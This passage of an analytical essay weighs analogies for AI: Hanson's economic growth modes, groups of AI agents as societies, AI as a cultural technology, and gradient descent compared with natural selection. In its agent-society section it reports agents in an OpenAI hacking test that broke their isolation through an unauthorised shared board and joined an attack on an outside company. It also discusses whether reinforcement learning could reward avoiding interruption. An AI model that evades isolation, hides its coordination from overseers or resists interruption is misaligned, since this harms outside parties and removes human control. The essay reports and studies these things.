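The last date, though it looks like a misprint, follows from how Hanson modelled the change from one mode to the next. If *x* is the output of the old mode and *y* that of the new one, he combined them as (*x*ᵃ + *y*ᵃ)^(1/*a*), which is ordinary addition when *a* is 1. The growth rate of the whole economy is a weighted average of the two modes' growth rates, with the new mode weighted by *y*ᵃ / (*x*ᵃ + *y*ᵃ). The larger *a* is, the more sudden the change.

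The best fit gave *a* = 2.4 for the arrival of farming and *a* = 0.094 for the arrival of industry. A lower *a* gives a new mode more influence on overall growth while it is still small. When the new mode is a thousandth of the size of the old one, its growth rate has about a third of the weight at industry's value of *a*, but less than a ten-millionth at farming's. Hanson took this to mean that farming replaced hunting, because both needed the same land and labour, whereas farming and industry helped each other. On this fit, the industrial mode does not overtake the farming mode until 2020, which is why the economy of the late twentieth century doubled about every 15 years rather than every 6.3.

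Hanson also suggested why faster modes did not come sooner. A new mode may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. Fast-growing sectors appear all the time, but most slow down when they reach the limits of the surrounding economy. Very rarely, one remakes the economy and keeps growing at its own pace.

### Redoing the extrapolation

Hanson projected the next growth mode by assuming that its speed-up would resemble one of the earlier three. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by each of those speed-ups gives doubling times of 2.1, 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. Even at the slowest of these rates, the economy would grow nearly seven-million-fold in a year. Hanson called the estimate remarkably precise and the growth rate amazing.

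The precision depends on choices that the reader can change. The table shows the same division with different inputs, all from Hanson's fits.

| Inputs | Projected doubling time |
|---|---|
| All three speed-ups | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks |
| Without the change from brains to hunting | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks |
| Without the change from hunting to farming | 2.1 to 2.3 weeks |
| Without the change from farming to industry | 1.3 to 2.1 weeks |
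| Older data, with hunters doubling every 130,000 years and a slower mode before them | 2.3 weeks to 7 months |
| A doubling time of 15 years for industry, as measured, in place of 6.3 | 3 weeks to 3 months |
| The Industrial Revolution treated as two steps | 3 weeks to 4 years |

Leaving out any one transition hardly changes the predicted doubling time, because the three speed-ups happen to be similar. Revising the ancient figures changes it a little more. A mailing-list message, *Re: Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*, reproduces the table from an earlier version of the paper, in which hunters doubled every 130,000 years. With that figure, the speed-up at the start of farming falls to 143-fold, and the predicted doubling time rises from 1.3 weeks to 2.3. But that version also had a different growth mode before hunting, with a doubling time of 1.4 million years. Hunting was only about ten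 times faster than that mode, and a tenfold speed-up today would mean an economy that doubles every seven months.

The projection depends most on how industry is treated. If the next speed-up equals the one from farming to industry, the projected doubling time is industry's doubling time squared, divided by farming's. An error of a factor of two in the industrial figure therefore becomes an error of a factor of four in the projection.

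Hanson's other model, which adds the modes together, needs two modes to get from farming to today's economy, with doubling times of 58 and 15 years. It fits almost as well, with an average error of 1.8 per cent and the same number of adjustable parameters. Hanson preferred the smoother model because he could find no natural interpretation of the 58-year mode. That is reasonable, but the forecast depends on it: the next doubling time is weeks under the smoother model and could be as long as four years under the other. His published forecasts have varied over the same range. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (June 1998) gave one month to four years. *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008) gave a week to a month, based on a current doubling time of 15 years and speed-ups of 60- to 250-fold. Those inputs yield three weeks to three months, and only the fitted doubling time of 6.3 years gives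 a week to a month.

### The date of the next mode

The predicted dates for the next transition are less reliable than the predicted speeds. If each mode multiplies the economy by a similar amount before the next one replaces it, the preferred model puts the end of the industrial mode in 1976 or 1996, based on hunting and farming, or in 2072, based on the brain era. Only the last of these dates is still in the future. In *Outside View of Singularity* (2008), Hanson concluded that the world was perhaps overdue for a transition, but one could equally conclude that the pattern no longer holds.

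Hanson also tried counting doublings from the date at which each mode began to dominate, which he put at 2020 for industry. With a doubling time of 6.3 years, the industrial mode would last until about 2067 if it went through as many doublings as farming (7.6), 2075 if it matched hunting (8.9), and 2120 if it matched brain size (16). When he refitted the model using only data up to 1900, the estimated start of industrial dominance moved to 2060, which would make all three dates forty years later. He accepted that timing estimates seemed less reliable than growth rates.

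Real output grew 37-fold between 1900 and 2000. Of the refitted models, the one that adds the modes predicted 35-fold growth, and the one Hanson preferred predicted 22-fold. This was a fair test of the curves, but it did not test whether the method can predict a new mode, because industry was already well under way in 1900.

We can test Hanson's rule by applying it to the eve of the Industrial Revolution, using his figures for brains, hunting and farming. Dividing farming's doubling time of 909 years by each of the two earlier speed-ups gives a next doubling time of 3.7 or 6 years. These are close to the 6.3 years in Hanson's fit, but a few times shorter than the 15 years that economists have measured. The predicted dates are much less accurate. If farming had lasted as many doublings as hunting, industry would have arrived around AD 3200, and if it had lasted as many as brain growth, around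 AD 9700.

A quarter of a century has passed since the paper, so its model can be checked against more recent growth. Hanson's *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing* (2004) still described the world as slowly approaching the six-year doubling time. The preferred model gives the two modes equal weight at the crossover in 2020, which implies growth of nearly 6 per cent a year. The world economy has been growing at about 3 per cent, which means doubling roughly every 23 years. If 23 years replaces 6.3 in the formula, the next mode would double in about seven months. That would still be extraordinary, but it is some thirteen times slower than 2.3 weeks.

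### Objections to the growth modes

There are very few cases to go on. In a comment on the forum LessWrong about a later version of the model, Brian Holtz objected that human history contains only two such transitions, and that calling them "phase shifts" makes people imagine a law behind them. Ege Erdil replied that nobody can assume today's growth rate will last for ever either, and that any forecast of future transitions needs some model. Erdil's argument supports making a forecast, but it is not a reason to trust this one to within a factor of ten.

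Other readers thought the list was too short. One commenter on *The Weak Inside View*, another essay from the 2008 debate, proposed adding the evolution of multicellular life. Hanson told critics of his selection to name the cases he had missed and show that they change the conclusion. His own alternative fit comes close to doing that. The data don't show whether the Industrial Revolution was one transition or two, and it reached Britain, the rest of Europe and Japan at different times, so any single date for the world is imprecise.

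The ancient figures are also very weak. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel found that the economist Michael Kremer's widely used population estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC appeared to come from one speculative paragraph in an older book. The historians Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who made some of the ancient estimates, wrote that they had not just pulled numbers out of the sky, then added "Well, not often" (quoted in Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the Human Trajectory*). Hanson's hunting mode is weaker still, because it depends on two population figures and an estimate of about 4 million people just before farming began.

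Garfinkel was mainly arguing against the theory that growth speeds up continuously as the economy gets larger, which is a rival to Hanson's model. He thought that a single jump around the Industrial Revolution explained the evidence at least as well. A single jump, however, provides no average from which to predict another. A commenter on Garfinkel's essay defended continuous acceleration, pointing out that Hanson's three separate modes have more adjustable parameters and fit the period since 1500 badly, although it is the only period with good data. Hanson had compared his curves with the simplest version of continuous acceleration, which had an average error of 10 per cent and predicted infinite output in 2004. The commenter had in mind a later version that allows for random ups and downs.

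Hanson conceded in *Testing My Growth Model* that data on the earliest eras are "pretty poor". If hunting was a single smooth growth mode, the sudden revolution in human behaviour that many had placed 50,000 years ago should not have happened. He cited archaeological finds that suggested gradual change: stone-pointed spears 200,000 years older than expected, and a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan with artefacts typical of much later sites. These finds count against a revolution 50,000 years ago, but they don't favour Hanson's model over continuous acceleration, which also predicts gradual change.

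The blog post *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* makes the deeper objection that the extrapolation has no mechanism behind it. Its example is a 100-megaton bomb dropped on New York. To judge whether the bomb would cause human extinction, we would work out what it does, not point out that past changes in the economy took centuries. Only then could we tell whether the economic trend was relevant. A reply in the comments, apparently by Hanson, says that the critic offers no other basis for estimating rates and appeals only to uncertainty.

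Hanson does have a mechanism, which he set out in the essay for IEEE Spectrum, but it is separate from the curve. Diminishing returns mean that even a spectacular improvement in one small sector does little for the whole economy. Human labour is different, because wages make up about two-thirds of all income in rich countries. Hanson pictures the tasks people do as land and the tasks machines do better as a rising sea. So far the sea has taken a little land at a time, and the people displaced have moved uphill to tasks that machines made more valuable. If most human tasks lie on a wide plateau, a small further rise would flood nearly all of it at once. Growth would then accelerate for three reasons:

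- Factories can make machine workers much faster than people can raise and educate children.
- The cost of computing has long fallen faster than the economy has grown, and the cost of workers would now fall with it.
- A larger computer industry would attract more research and improve its products faster still.

This argument would hold even if there had never been a farming revolution. It also gives a longer doubling time. A reader of *Testing My Growth Model* quotes another of Hanson's papers, which uses standard growth economics to calculate the effect of machine intelligence and gets 18 months, more than thirty times as long as 2.3 weeks. The mechanism supports a large acceleration, but the evidence for a doubling time of weeks comes only from the curve.

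The curve doesn't identify AI as the cause, either. In the essay, Hanson expected the machine workers to be software copies of scanned human brains. In *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he told AI Impacts that AI was probably at least a century away, perhaps several. In a more recent statement, quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he places a transition in the next few centuries, most likely caused by AI, after which the economy would double every few months or faster.

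After these objections, the comparison supports only the modest point that a long run of steady growth cannot rule out a break in the trend. The same point held up in Yudkowsky's comparison with the first replicator. *A note on historical economic growth* also draws it from Hanson's paper. It finds no strong reason why growth modes should follow a regular pattern, and accepts his projection only as a reasonable best guess if they do.

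### Who would gain from a new growth mode

Hanson also used the earlier transitions to predict how evenly the gains from the next one would spread. In *Outside View of Singularity* he argued that those who start a new mode of growth have gained less of an advantage each time, and gave three reasons. The economy now doubles in fewer generations. People can copy an idea without being displaced by those who had it first. Economies also depend on each other over larger distances, which makes it harder for a small group to push the others aside. Britain, for example, began the Industrial Revolution but did not gain much on the rest of Western Europe, although Western Europe gained a good deal on everyone else. Hanson therefore expected only moderate inequality, and did not expect an AI in a basement to take over the world.

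The same revolution supports other conclusions if one changes what an AI company stands for.

| If an AI company is like | What happened in the Industrial Revolution | What would follow for AI |
|---|---|---|
| An individual | Some manufacturers became rich, but none ruled a country by owning the best mill | Some companies become very rich and none dominates |
| A country | Britain led, and its neighbours caught up | The leading companies dominate as a group and check one another |
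| A continent | Europe conquered or controlled much of the world | One company, or one closely linked group, dominates everyone else |

We can't tell from history which row to use, because that depends on how fast know-how leaks from the leader to its rivals compared with how fast the leader grows. Suppose a company keeps a breakthrough to itself for six months while its rivals don't grow. If its output doubles every 18 months, it gains about 26 per cent on them. At a doubling time of three months it gains fourfold, and at 2.3 weeks about 2,500-fold. Hanson's forecast of very fast growth is therefore hard to reconcile with his forecast of moderate inequality, unless secrets also leak in weeks. He does consider the case where the leader's advantage lasts for a fixed share of a doubling time. But a rival that has to build data centres or train staff can't do so faster just because the economy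 has sped up.

One of Hanson's readers pointed out that farming and industrial methods were hard to hide, whereas a company can keep an AI's code on its own servers and sell only its services. This makes the company more isolated, like a continent surrounded by ocean. Employees changing jobs and some developers publishing their models' parameters reduce this isolation.

The moderate inequality Hanson describes is between producers of AI, and it is compatible with extreme inequality between people who own machines and people who own only their labour. He expected human labour to earn only a small part of all income after the transition, although he thought a small share of so much wealth would be enough for people to live on comfortably. The economist Jean-Paul Carvalho of Oxford University compares those who control AI with everybody else, and considers the closest precedent to be the cultural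 devastation that colonialism brought to indigenous societies. He argues that without competition policy and changes to political institutions, the resulting inequality would far exceed anything seen so far, and the growth might never arrive.

### Groups of AI agents as a society

The growth comparison doesn't require AI systems to interact with one another, but a civilisation in the everyday sense requires its members to do so. Since 2024, researchers have been able to observe large groups of AI agents interacting. It is hard to tell whether such agents have formed a working institution or are only talking about one. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about elections, taxes and churches, so they can produce the vocabulary of a society without having any of its working institutions.

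The company Altera ran an early large experiment, *Project Sid* (2024), in the video game *Minecraft*, where players gather materials and build things. Its simulations held from ten to more than a thousand agents, each driven by a language model. In one simulation, the agents of a village started out alike, with a common goal, and gradually took up different jobs such as farming, building and standing guard. When the researchers removed the component that tracked other agents' intentions, the agents did not settle into lasting specialities. In another, the researchers gave the agents a tax law and a way to amend it, and planted a few agents to campaign for or against the tax. The others voted, and afterwards paid more or less tax depending on how the law had changed. In the largest simulation, the researchers planted priests of a joke religion, Pastafarianism, and measured how far its vocabulary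 spread through the towns.

Altera measured the division of labour, tax payments and the spread of certain words. The division of labour is the most impressive result, because nobody assigned the jobs and the researchers showed that it depended on a particular component. The terms "government" and "religion" overstate the other two results, since the researchers wrote the tax law, set up the vote and introduced the creed. An agent can also mention the Flying Spaghetti Monster without holding a belief that changes how it behaves.

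Moltbook, an online forum that opened in January 2026, had far more participants and much less control. AI agents post and comment there, and people are supposed only to watch. Within days it claimed more than a million registered agents, and newspapers reported that the agents had founded a religion and were discussing how to hide from humans. The security company Wiz then found that about 17,000 people owned the roughly 1.5 million registered agents, and that a person could easily pose as an agent and post.

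Two studies from February 2026 looked for the features that would make Moltbook a society. In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Ming Li and colleagues measured whether agents changed what they wrote after interacting with others. They found very little adaptation and no agents with lasting influence. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Ning Li used the timing of posts to look for human steering. Agents that run by themselves post at regular intervals, and a person's instructions disrupt that rhythm. None of the famous episodes Ning Li traced began with an agent that was clearly acting alone.

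The researchers measured activity, influence and signs of human control. The "religion" and "conspiracy" were mostly names that observers gave to striking posts. The results are specific to that forum in its first weeks. Agents with better memories, or with tasks that required cooperation, might well influence one another more.

Something of that kind happened in July 2026, during a test of the hacking abilities of OpenAI's agents. The research organisation METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged tens of thousands of messages and files through an unauthorised shared board. More than half of them joined an attack on an outside company. Unlike the posts on Moltbook, these messages were part of an effort to get something done and had consequences outside the test.

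This is much better evidence of cooperation than posts about religion. But communication and joint action are only two features of a society, and a crowd that forms for an afternoon can have both. Calling the agents a society would also imply that members enforce rules on each other, or that newcomers learn customs and keep them up after the founders have gone. Whether the agents form a society may make little difference to safety. They can do harm together without having a civilisation, so signs of one are the wrong thing for a developer to wait for.

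### AI as a cultural technology

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (*Science*, 2025), Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argue that a large model is better understood as a way for people to use what other people have learned. They group large models with writing, print, markets, bureaucracies and representative democracy, and reject the view of AI systems as members of a new society.

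Markets, bureaucracies and language models are alike in how they handle information. No one knows everything that affects the supply of and demand for wheat, but a market condenses what millions of buyers and sellers know into a price. A bureaucracy condenses people's circumstances into categories on a form, so that an official can deal with strangers. Both lose a great deal of information but let people coordinate on a scale that would otherwise be impossible. A language model condenses an enormous body of text into its parameters, and a user can draw on that text and recombine it by asking a question. By the tests for a good analogy, this one is strong, because the shared feature, condensing scattered knowledge, also produces the projected effects.

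Seeing AI as a cultural technology leads to different expectations from Hanson's. He treats AI as a new supply of workers, so the important facts are what a machine worker costs and how quickly factories can produce more. If AI is a cultural technology, it makes human knowledge easier to use but still depends on people to keep producing it. We should then expect models to do best where the written record is rich, and to need new evidence from experiments or human experience to go beyond it. This view also gives no reason to expect a sudden takeover by the models themselves, since it treats them as something like a library, with no goals of their own.

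The remaining dangers are familiar. Print and bureaucracy changed who held power, and people spent generations building institutions to restrain them, such as libel law and the right of appeal. Farrell and his co-authors raise similar questions about AI: whether it makes culture more uniform, and how the gains are divided between those who produce knowledge and those who own the systems that summarise it. This view need not be comforting, since markets and bureaucracies have done terrible damage without having intentions.

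The comparison fits pretraining on human writing better than it fits reinforcement learning. A model that earns reward whenever its code runs can find solutions that appear nowhere in the written record, so what it learns is no longer only a summary of what people knew. The comparison also fits chatbots better than agents. A price or a printed book does nothing until somebody acts on it, whereas the agents in OpenAI's test carried out long tasks and sent one another messages that no person had asked for. Bureaucracies do act, but through officials, who can refuse an order or resign. Explaining the agents' own behaviour requires looking at what training does to a model, even though a defender of the cultural view can rightly say that people built the agents, set the test and failed to secure it.

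## How far gradient descent resembles natural selection

### Turing's child machine

In a paper on whether machines could think, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) compared making a learning machine with evolution. He estimated that about sixty programmers would need fifty years to write a program that could pass for a human in conversation, and he wanted a quicker method. He proposed writing a much simpler program, resembling a child's mind, and then educating it. The first child machine would probably learn badly, so the experimenter would build another and see whether it learned better.

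Turing compared the structure of the child machine to an organism's hereditary material, changes to that structure to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. He expected the experimenter to be faster than evolution, because the survival of the fittest is a slow way to measure advantages. An experimenter who traced a weakness to its cause could also think of a change to fix it, without waiting for a lucky mutation.

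Turing treated education as a separate process, in which a teacher uses rewards, punishments and instructions to change a machine that the experimenter has already built. In his scheme, gradient descent is a form of education, because it adjusts a network whose design the developers have fixed. Developers who compare several designs and keep the one that learns best do what Turing's experimenter does. Later writers have often compared natural selection with training itself, and the mathematical arguments for a resemblance are about that comparison.

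### The Price equation and the slope of fitness

In 1970 the geneticist George Price published an equation for how the average of any trait changes from one generation to the next. The evolutionary biologist Steven Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, writes it like this:

Δθ̄ = Cov(*w*, θ) + E(*w*Δθ)

- θ is the value of the trait in one individual, θ̄ is its average over the population, and Δθ̄ is the change in that average over a generation.
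- *w* is relative fitness, the number of offspring an individual leaves divided by the population's average.
- Cov(*w*, θ) is the covariance of fitness and the trait. It is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more offspring.
- Δθ, inside the last term, is the difference between a parent's value and the average value of its offspring. E takes the average over all parents, and multiplying by *w* gives more weight to parents with more offspring.

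The first term is the effect of selection and the second is the effect of imperfect inheritance. For the aphids described earlier, let θ be 1 for a dark aphid and 0 for a pale one. θ̄ is then the share of dark aphids, which starts at 0.1. The average number of offspring is 2.1, so *w* is about 1.43 (3/2.1) for dark aphids and 0.95 (2/2.1) for pale ones. The first term, the covariance, is 0.043. Offspring have their parent's colour, so the second term is zero and the dark share rises to 14.3 per cent. In the version where colour is not inherited, the second term is −0.043 and cancels the first, so the share doesn't change.

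Price's equation is true of any population, because it only rearranges the definition of a change in an average. It becomes informative when we add facts about fitness. Suppose that inheritance is exact, and draw the straight line that best fits relative fitness against the trait. If the slope of that line is *f*, the covariance equals *f* multiplied by the variance of the trait. For several traits at once, the result is

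Δθ̄ = **M***f*

where *f* lists the slope for each trait and **M** is a grid that holds the variance of each trait and the covariance of each pair. Biologists call this the Lande equation. As the variation in the population gets smaller, *f* approaches the slope of the logarithm of fitness at the population's average. The average therefore moves uphill in fitness, and it moves furthest in the directions in which individuals vary most.

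Gradient descent changes the parameters by −η∇L, where η is the learning rate and L is the loss. This matches the rule for natural selection if the logarithm of fitness equals minus the loss plus a constant, and if the parameters vary independently, each with the same small variance, equal to η.

### One step of each from the same point

Suppose a model has two parameters, *x* and *y*, and the loss L = (*x*² + 4*y*²)/2. The slopes are *x* and 4*y*. At the point (4, 1), the loss is 10 and both slopes are 4. With η = 0.01, a gradient step lowers each parameter by 0.04, to (3.96, 0.96).

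Now suppose a parent at (4, 1) produces equal numbers of four kinds of mutant, one for each combination of moving the first parameter up or down by 0.1 and the second up or down by 0.1. The variance of each parameter is 0.1² = 0.01, the same as η. Suppose also that each mutant's number of offspring is proportional to e^(−L), so that a mutant whose loss is 0.8 lower than another's leaves about 2.2 times as many.

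| Mutant | Loss | Share before selection | Share after selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3.9, 0.9) | 9.225 | 25% | 48% |
| (3.9, 1.1) | 10.025 | 25% | 21% |
| (4.1, 0.9) | 10.025 | 25% | 21% |
| (4.1, 1.1) | 10.825 | 25% | 10% |

The average after selection is (3.962, 0.962), within about 5 per cent of the gradient step. Different mutants give quite different results.

| Procedure, starting from (4, 1) | New average | Loss there |
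|---|---|---|
| Gradient step, η = 0.01 | (3.96, 0.96) | 9.68 |
| Selection among the four mutants | (3.962, 0.962) | 9.70 |
| Selection when only *x* varies, by 0.1 | (3.962, 1) | 9.85 |
| Selection between (4.1, 0.9) and (3.9, 1.1) | (4, 1) | 10 |
| Gradient step, η = 1 | (0, −3) | 18 |
| Selection among four mutants that differ by 1 | (3.001, 0.001) | 4.50 |

If only *x* varies in the population, selection can't change *y*, however steep the slope in *y*. If every mutant's gain in *x* is cancelled by an equal loss in *y*, selection changes neither, even though both slopes are steep. Gradient descent would lower both parameters in either case.

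The last two rows show large steps. The gradient step overshoots the minimum in *y* and increases the loss. Selection cannot overshoot in this way because it can only change the proportions of existing mutants, none of which has an *x* below 3 or a *y* below 0. Selection also reduces the variation it depends on. One round among the original four mutants cuts the variance of each parameter by 14 per cent, so the next round would move the population less unless new mutations arose.

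### The formal results and their conditions

*Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (Whitelam, Selin and colleagues, 2020) proved that gradient descent resembles a form of evolution that requires no population. The procedure starts with a single network and adds a random number with mean zero and standard deviation σ to every parameter. If the loss does not rise, the procedure keeps the change. If the loss rises by ΔL, it keeps the change with probability e^(−βΔL), where β sets how strict the test is, and otherwise restores the old parameters.

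As the mutations become very small, this procedure turns into gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2, plus random noise. The rate is divided by two because the software accepts every helpful mutation, so the slope affects only the harmful ones. At the point (4, 1), with σ = 0.1 and β = 1, each parameter falls by about 0.02 per step on average, but the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.1, so the descent looks smooth only when averaged over many runs. If the slope stayed the same, the average progress would take 25 steps to equal the typical random wandering.

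If the software rejects every mutation that raises the loss, the average step has the same length however steep the slope, which corresponds to a variant called clipped gradient descent. Whitelam and colleagues checked the correspondence in simulations of shallow and deep networks, using mutations of ordinary size. They exclude more elaborate evolutionary methods, such as those in which networks exchange information or mutations change a network's wiring.

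*Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD* (Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic, 2023) starts from a population genetics model in which mutations are rare enough that selection acts on each one separately. The paper's algorithm tries many random changes of limited size and keeps the best. The paper proves that this algorithm's update approaches, on average, that of stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the slope of the loss from a small batch of examples. The proof assumes that the number of changes tried grows without limit, that the loss surface is smooth nearby, that the slope is not zero and that the steps are very small. It doesn't cover algorithms that combine several individuals.

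The first assumption is demanding. With two parameters, a random change points within 45 degrees of the steepest direction a quarter of the time. With a hundred parameters, this happens less than once in 10¹⁶ tries, according to a formula from Kucharavy and colleagues, and a large language model has billions of parameters. A mutation can be useful without pointing so accurately, and they say that practical algorithms don't need an infinite population. Still, testing a mutant yields only its loss, a single number, whereas calculating the gradient yields a slope for every parameter. Turing noticed a similar limit on teaching by reward and punishment, since the pupil receives no more information than the rewards and punishments carry.

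Frank covers many more methods with what he calls the force-metric-bias law:

Δθ = **M***f* + *b* + ξ

The force *f* is the slope of performance, and the metric **M** determines how far that slope moves each parameter. The bias *b* includes momentum, which adds part of the earlier steps to later ones, and ξ is random noise. In natural selection, **M** is the population's grid of variances. In gradient descent, it is η for every parameter. Newton's method calculates **M** from the curvature of the loss. From (4, 1), it would move *x* four units and *y* one unit, reaching the minimum at (0, 0) in one step.

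The law also covers Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Suppose a doctor gives a diagnosis a probability of 10 per cent, then gets a test result that is one and a half times as likely if the diagnosis is right as if it is wrong. The probability rises to 14.3 per cent, by the same arithmetic as the share of dark aphids. The law divides any change into parts, and it is useful because it makes different methods easy to compare. Frank doesn't present it as a hypothesis that experiments could refute.

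In *Direct From Darwin*, the philosopher Daniel Grimmer (2026) argues that these results are incomplete as accounts of evolution. Whitelam and colleagues took their acceptance rule from physics, and Kucharavy and colleagues reached only the basic form of gradient descent. Frank's law classifies an algorithm but doesn't identify an evolutionary process that would carry it out. Grimmer therefore starts with an asexual population in which mutations arise regardless of whether they help the organism, and an organism's fitness doesn't depend on how common the other types are.

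He divides this population into lineages with little variation, and shows that the average of each lineage climbs the slope of log fitness, with some random drift. To a first approximation, the variance of the drift must be

W = μ²I − (V′ − V)

where μ is the typical size of a mutation, I applies it equally to every parameter, and V and V′ are the lineage's variance before and after the generation. Mutation adds variation in every generation, and whatever part of it does not widen the lineage has to appear as random movement of its average.

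Once this noise is added, stochastic gradient descent and several relatives of Newton's method faithfully simulate an evolving asexual lineage. Adam, a widely used training method, does so only after Grimmer alters its momentum term. This is more than a loose resemblance, but it applies to modified algorithms, since the noise in ordinary training comes from the choice of examples and need not follow Grimmer's formula.

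Results like these can justify applying some findings from evolutionary biology to gradient descent. Biologists have found that when mutations are frequent, organisms on a broad, low peak of fitness can displace those on a high, narrow one, because their offspring suffer less from random changes. Researchers have proposed that noise in training steers networks towards flat regions of the loss, where small changes in the parameters do little harm. The comparison is good because both effects are caused by random changes, to genes in organisms and to parameters in networks. Many researchers also believe that flat regions help a network to handle new examples, but Kucharavy and colleagues used the equivalence to argue that flatness has more to do with redundancy, meaning that a network can recognise the same feature in several ways.

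### What the equations leave out

The equivalence holds when a population is so concentrated that its average describes it well. A spread-out population can do things that a single network cannot. Grimmer imagines a maze in which fitness is the same everywhere in the corridors, falls to zero at the walls and is higher beyond the only exit. Mutation gradually spreads the population along the corridors until a few individuals get out, and their descendants take over. Gradient descent would never leave its starting point in a corridor, because the slope there is zero.

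Many organisms also reproduce sexually. Recombination can bring together useful mutations from different ancestors, but it can break up combinations of genes that worked well. Gradient descent does not combine one network with another, and neither Grimmer's derivation nor the theorem of Kucharavy and colleagues includes recombination.

In nature, organisms are part of one another's environment. The value of an aphid's colour depends on what its predators have learned to look for, which depends on the colours of other aphids. Grimmer allows fitness to change between generations but not in response to the mix of types in the population. Pretraining fits this assumption well, since the text does not change as the network learns. Reinforcement learning fits it less well, because the model's answers affect what it learns from.

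The most important omission is copying. That mutants with a low loss left more offspring was an assumption of the worked example. In nature, no one stipulates which traits leave more offspring. Fitness is a count of offspring, and a trait can spread in any way that raises the count. In training, the loss takes the place of fitness in the equation, but a low loss doesn't produce extra copies of the network. Developers can also replace the loss, whereas nobody chose the rule that organisms with more surviving offspring become more common.

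### Why a shared rule does not imply shared motives

Even if gradient descent follows the same equation as natural selection, which gave animals a drive to survive, that doesn't show that training will give AI systems such a drive. Under the tests for analogies, the inference depends on what produced the drive in animals. A dead animal has no more offspring, so inherited tendencies to avoid danger usually went with higher fitness. In the Price equation, this appears as a positive covariance between caution and *w*. The equation would be just as true of a species in which caution reduced the number of offspring.

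Training would favour self-preservation only if behaviour that keeps the system running lowered the loss or raised the reward. In pretraining, the network's continued existence has no effect on the loss. In reinforcement learning, however, if a system loses reward whenever someone interrupts its task, training might strengthen behaviour that prevents interruptions. The evidence for this would come from the task and the reward, and would be equally strong if gradient descent did not resemble natural selection at all.

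The equations also describe how numbers change, not what the resulting system thinks or wants. They apply to things that have no motives. Bacteria evolve by the Lande equation, and the mathematics that Whitelam and colleagues borrowed originally described a particle that drifts downhill while its surroundings jostle it. The doctor's diagnosis, which has no motives either, gained probability in the same way that the dark aphids gained numbers.

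None of this shows that trained systems will be free of dangerous goals. That depends on what training rewards and how closely it controls what a system learns. People disagree about how close that control is, because genes control an animal's learning only indirectly. Selection among finished systems is a different process, in which copying does matter.

### Erden's argument from the gaps in evolutionary theory

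The computer scientist Zeki Doruk Erden also compares machine learning with evolution, but he draws on the history of evolutionary theory. In the twentieth century, most biologists worked within the Modern Synthesis, which joined Darwin's natural selection with Gregor Mendel's genetics. It explained how selection changes the frequency of genes, but explained little about how genes build a body. In *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation*, Erden and Faltings (2025) argue that machine learning has the same outlook and corresponding weaknesses.

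| In the Modern Synthesis | In machine learning, according to Erden and Faltings |
|---|---|
| Evolution is a gradual search, so bursts of rapid change remain unexplained | Learning is a gradual search, so it is slow, and new learning destroys old |
| Past adaptations have no general way to make later ones easier | What a network has learned helps later learning only as a good starting point |
| The theory ignores the internal structure of organisms | Networks lack clear structure, so people can't understand or modify their parts |

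Biologists filled many of these gaps by studying embryos. They found that genes often switch other genes on or off, so a small change to a switch can start a whole process in a new place or time. In one experiment, fruit flies grew eye-like structures on their wings. Erden and Faltings infer that AI needs similar principles, including switches that turn learned skills on or off, and parts that connect through simple signals. They say they don't mean to match items such as genes and parameters one to one.

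The inference is weak because a theory can omit something that the system it describes has. Organisms had genetic switches even when biologists' models left them out. Similarly, a network may develop internal structure during training even though engineers don't specify it. Erden and Faltings have a partial answer, because a program that implements only what a theory contains will lack whatever the theory omits. They observe that basic genetic algorithms can't produce large new structures by themselves. To extend this to gradient descent, they would need to show that networks lack the same abilities for the same reason.

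In *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI* (2025), Erden suggests that gradient descent works like a single round of selection, in which the random starting parameters supply all the variation and training strengthens the useful ones. But gradient descent can move a parameter to a value that was nowhere in the starting network, while selection can only change the proportions of variants that already exist.

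The loss of old knowledge is a real problem, but it has a simpler explanation. Suppose a model with one parameter, *w*, has a loss of (*w* − 3)² on one task and (*w* + 1)² on another. Training on the first task brings *w* to 3. Training on the second then brings it to −1, where the loss on the first task is 16, because the second loss doesn't include performance on the first task. Training on both together brings *w* to 1, with a loss of 4 on each. Erden and Faltings also describe this mechanism, and report that large networks can keep both skills if developers mix the tasks or repeat old examples. Evolution can also lose earlier adaptations despite its genetic switches, as happened when tapeworms lost their gut.

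The claim about later learning undervalues the good starting point. Pretraining gives an assistant such a start, and most of its abilities depend on it. In *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025), Erden replies that language models owe their range of abilities to the enormous amount of text available, and that their parameters don't change when they adapt to a prompt. Both points are correct, and they identify a difference from animals, which keep learning throughout their lives. But the evidence for that difference comes entirely from studying language models, not from the history of biology.

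The biological side of the comparison is also open to question. Erden and Faltings say that organisms have become more complex at an accelerating rate, and that the Modern Synthesis cannot explain this. Yet they accept that the main events on their list, from the first life to the human genus, are spread fairly evenly over time. The acceleration therefore depends on how one measures complexity, and a list that ends with humans encourages the old view of evolution as a ladder.

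Erden and Faltings also say that their argument applies to many other methods that improve a solution step by step. If so, the limits they describe come from step-by-step search, and engineers can study them without reference to evolution. Biology may still suggest useful designs. Erden and Faltings present two learning systems built on developmental principles and claim that these overcome several of the problems. Comparing such systems with large networks on the same tasks would test that claim. Erden acknowledges that two early systems of this kind ran into difficulties with their size.

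## What human desires show about the aims of evolution

People who expect AI systems to develop goals of their own often point to humans as a precedent. They compare what a process selects for with what the resulting minds want. Their argument doesn't require gradient descent to follow the same equation as natural selection.

1. Natural selection optimised humans for inclusive genetic fitness.
2. Humans pursue other things.
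3. Training stands to AI as natural selection stood to humans.
4. So a trained AI will pursue something other than its training target.

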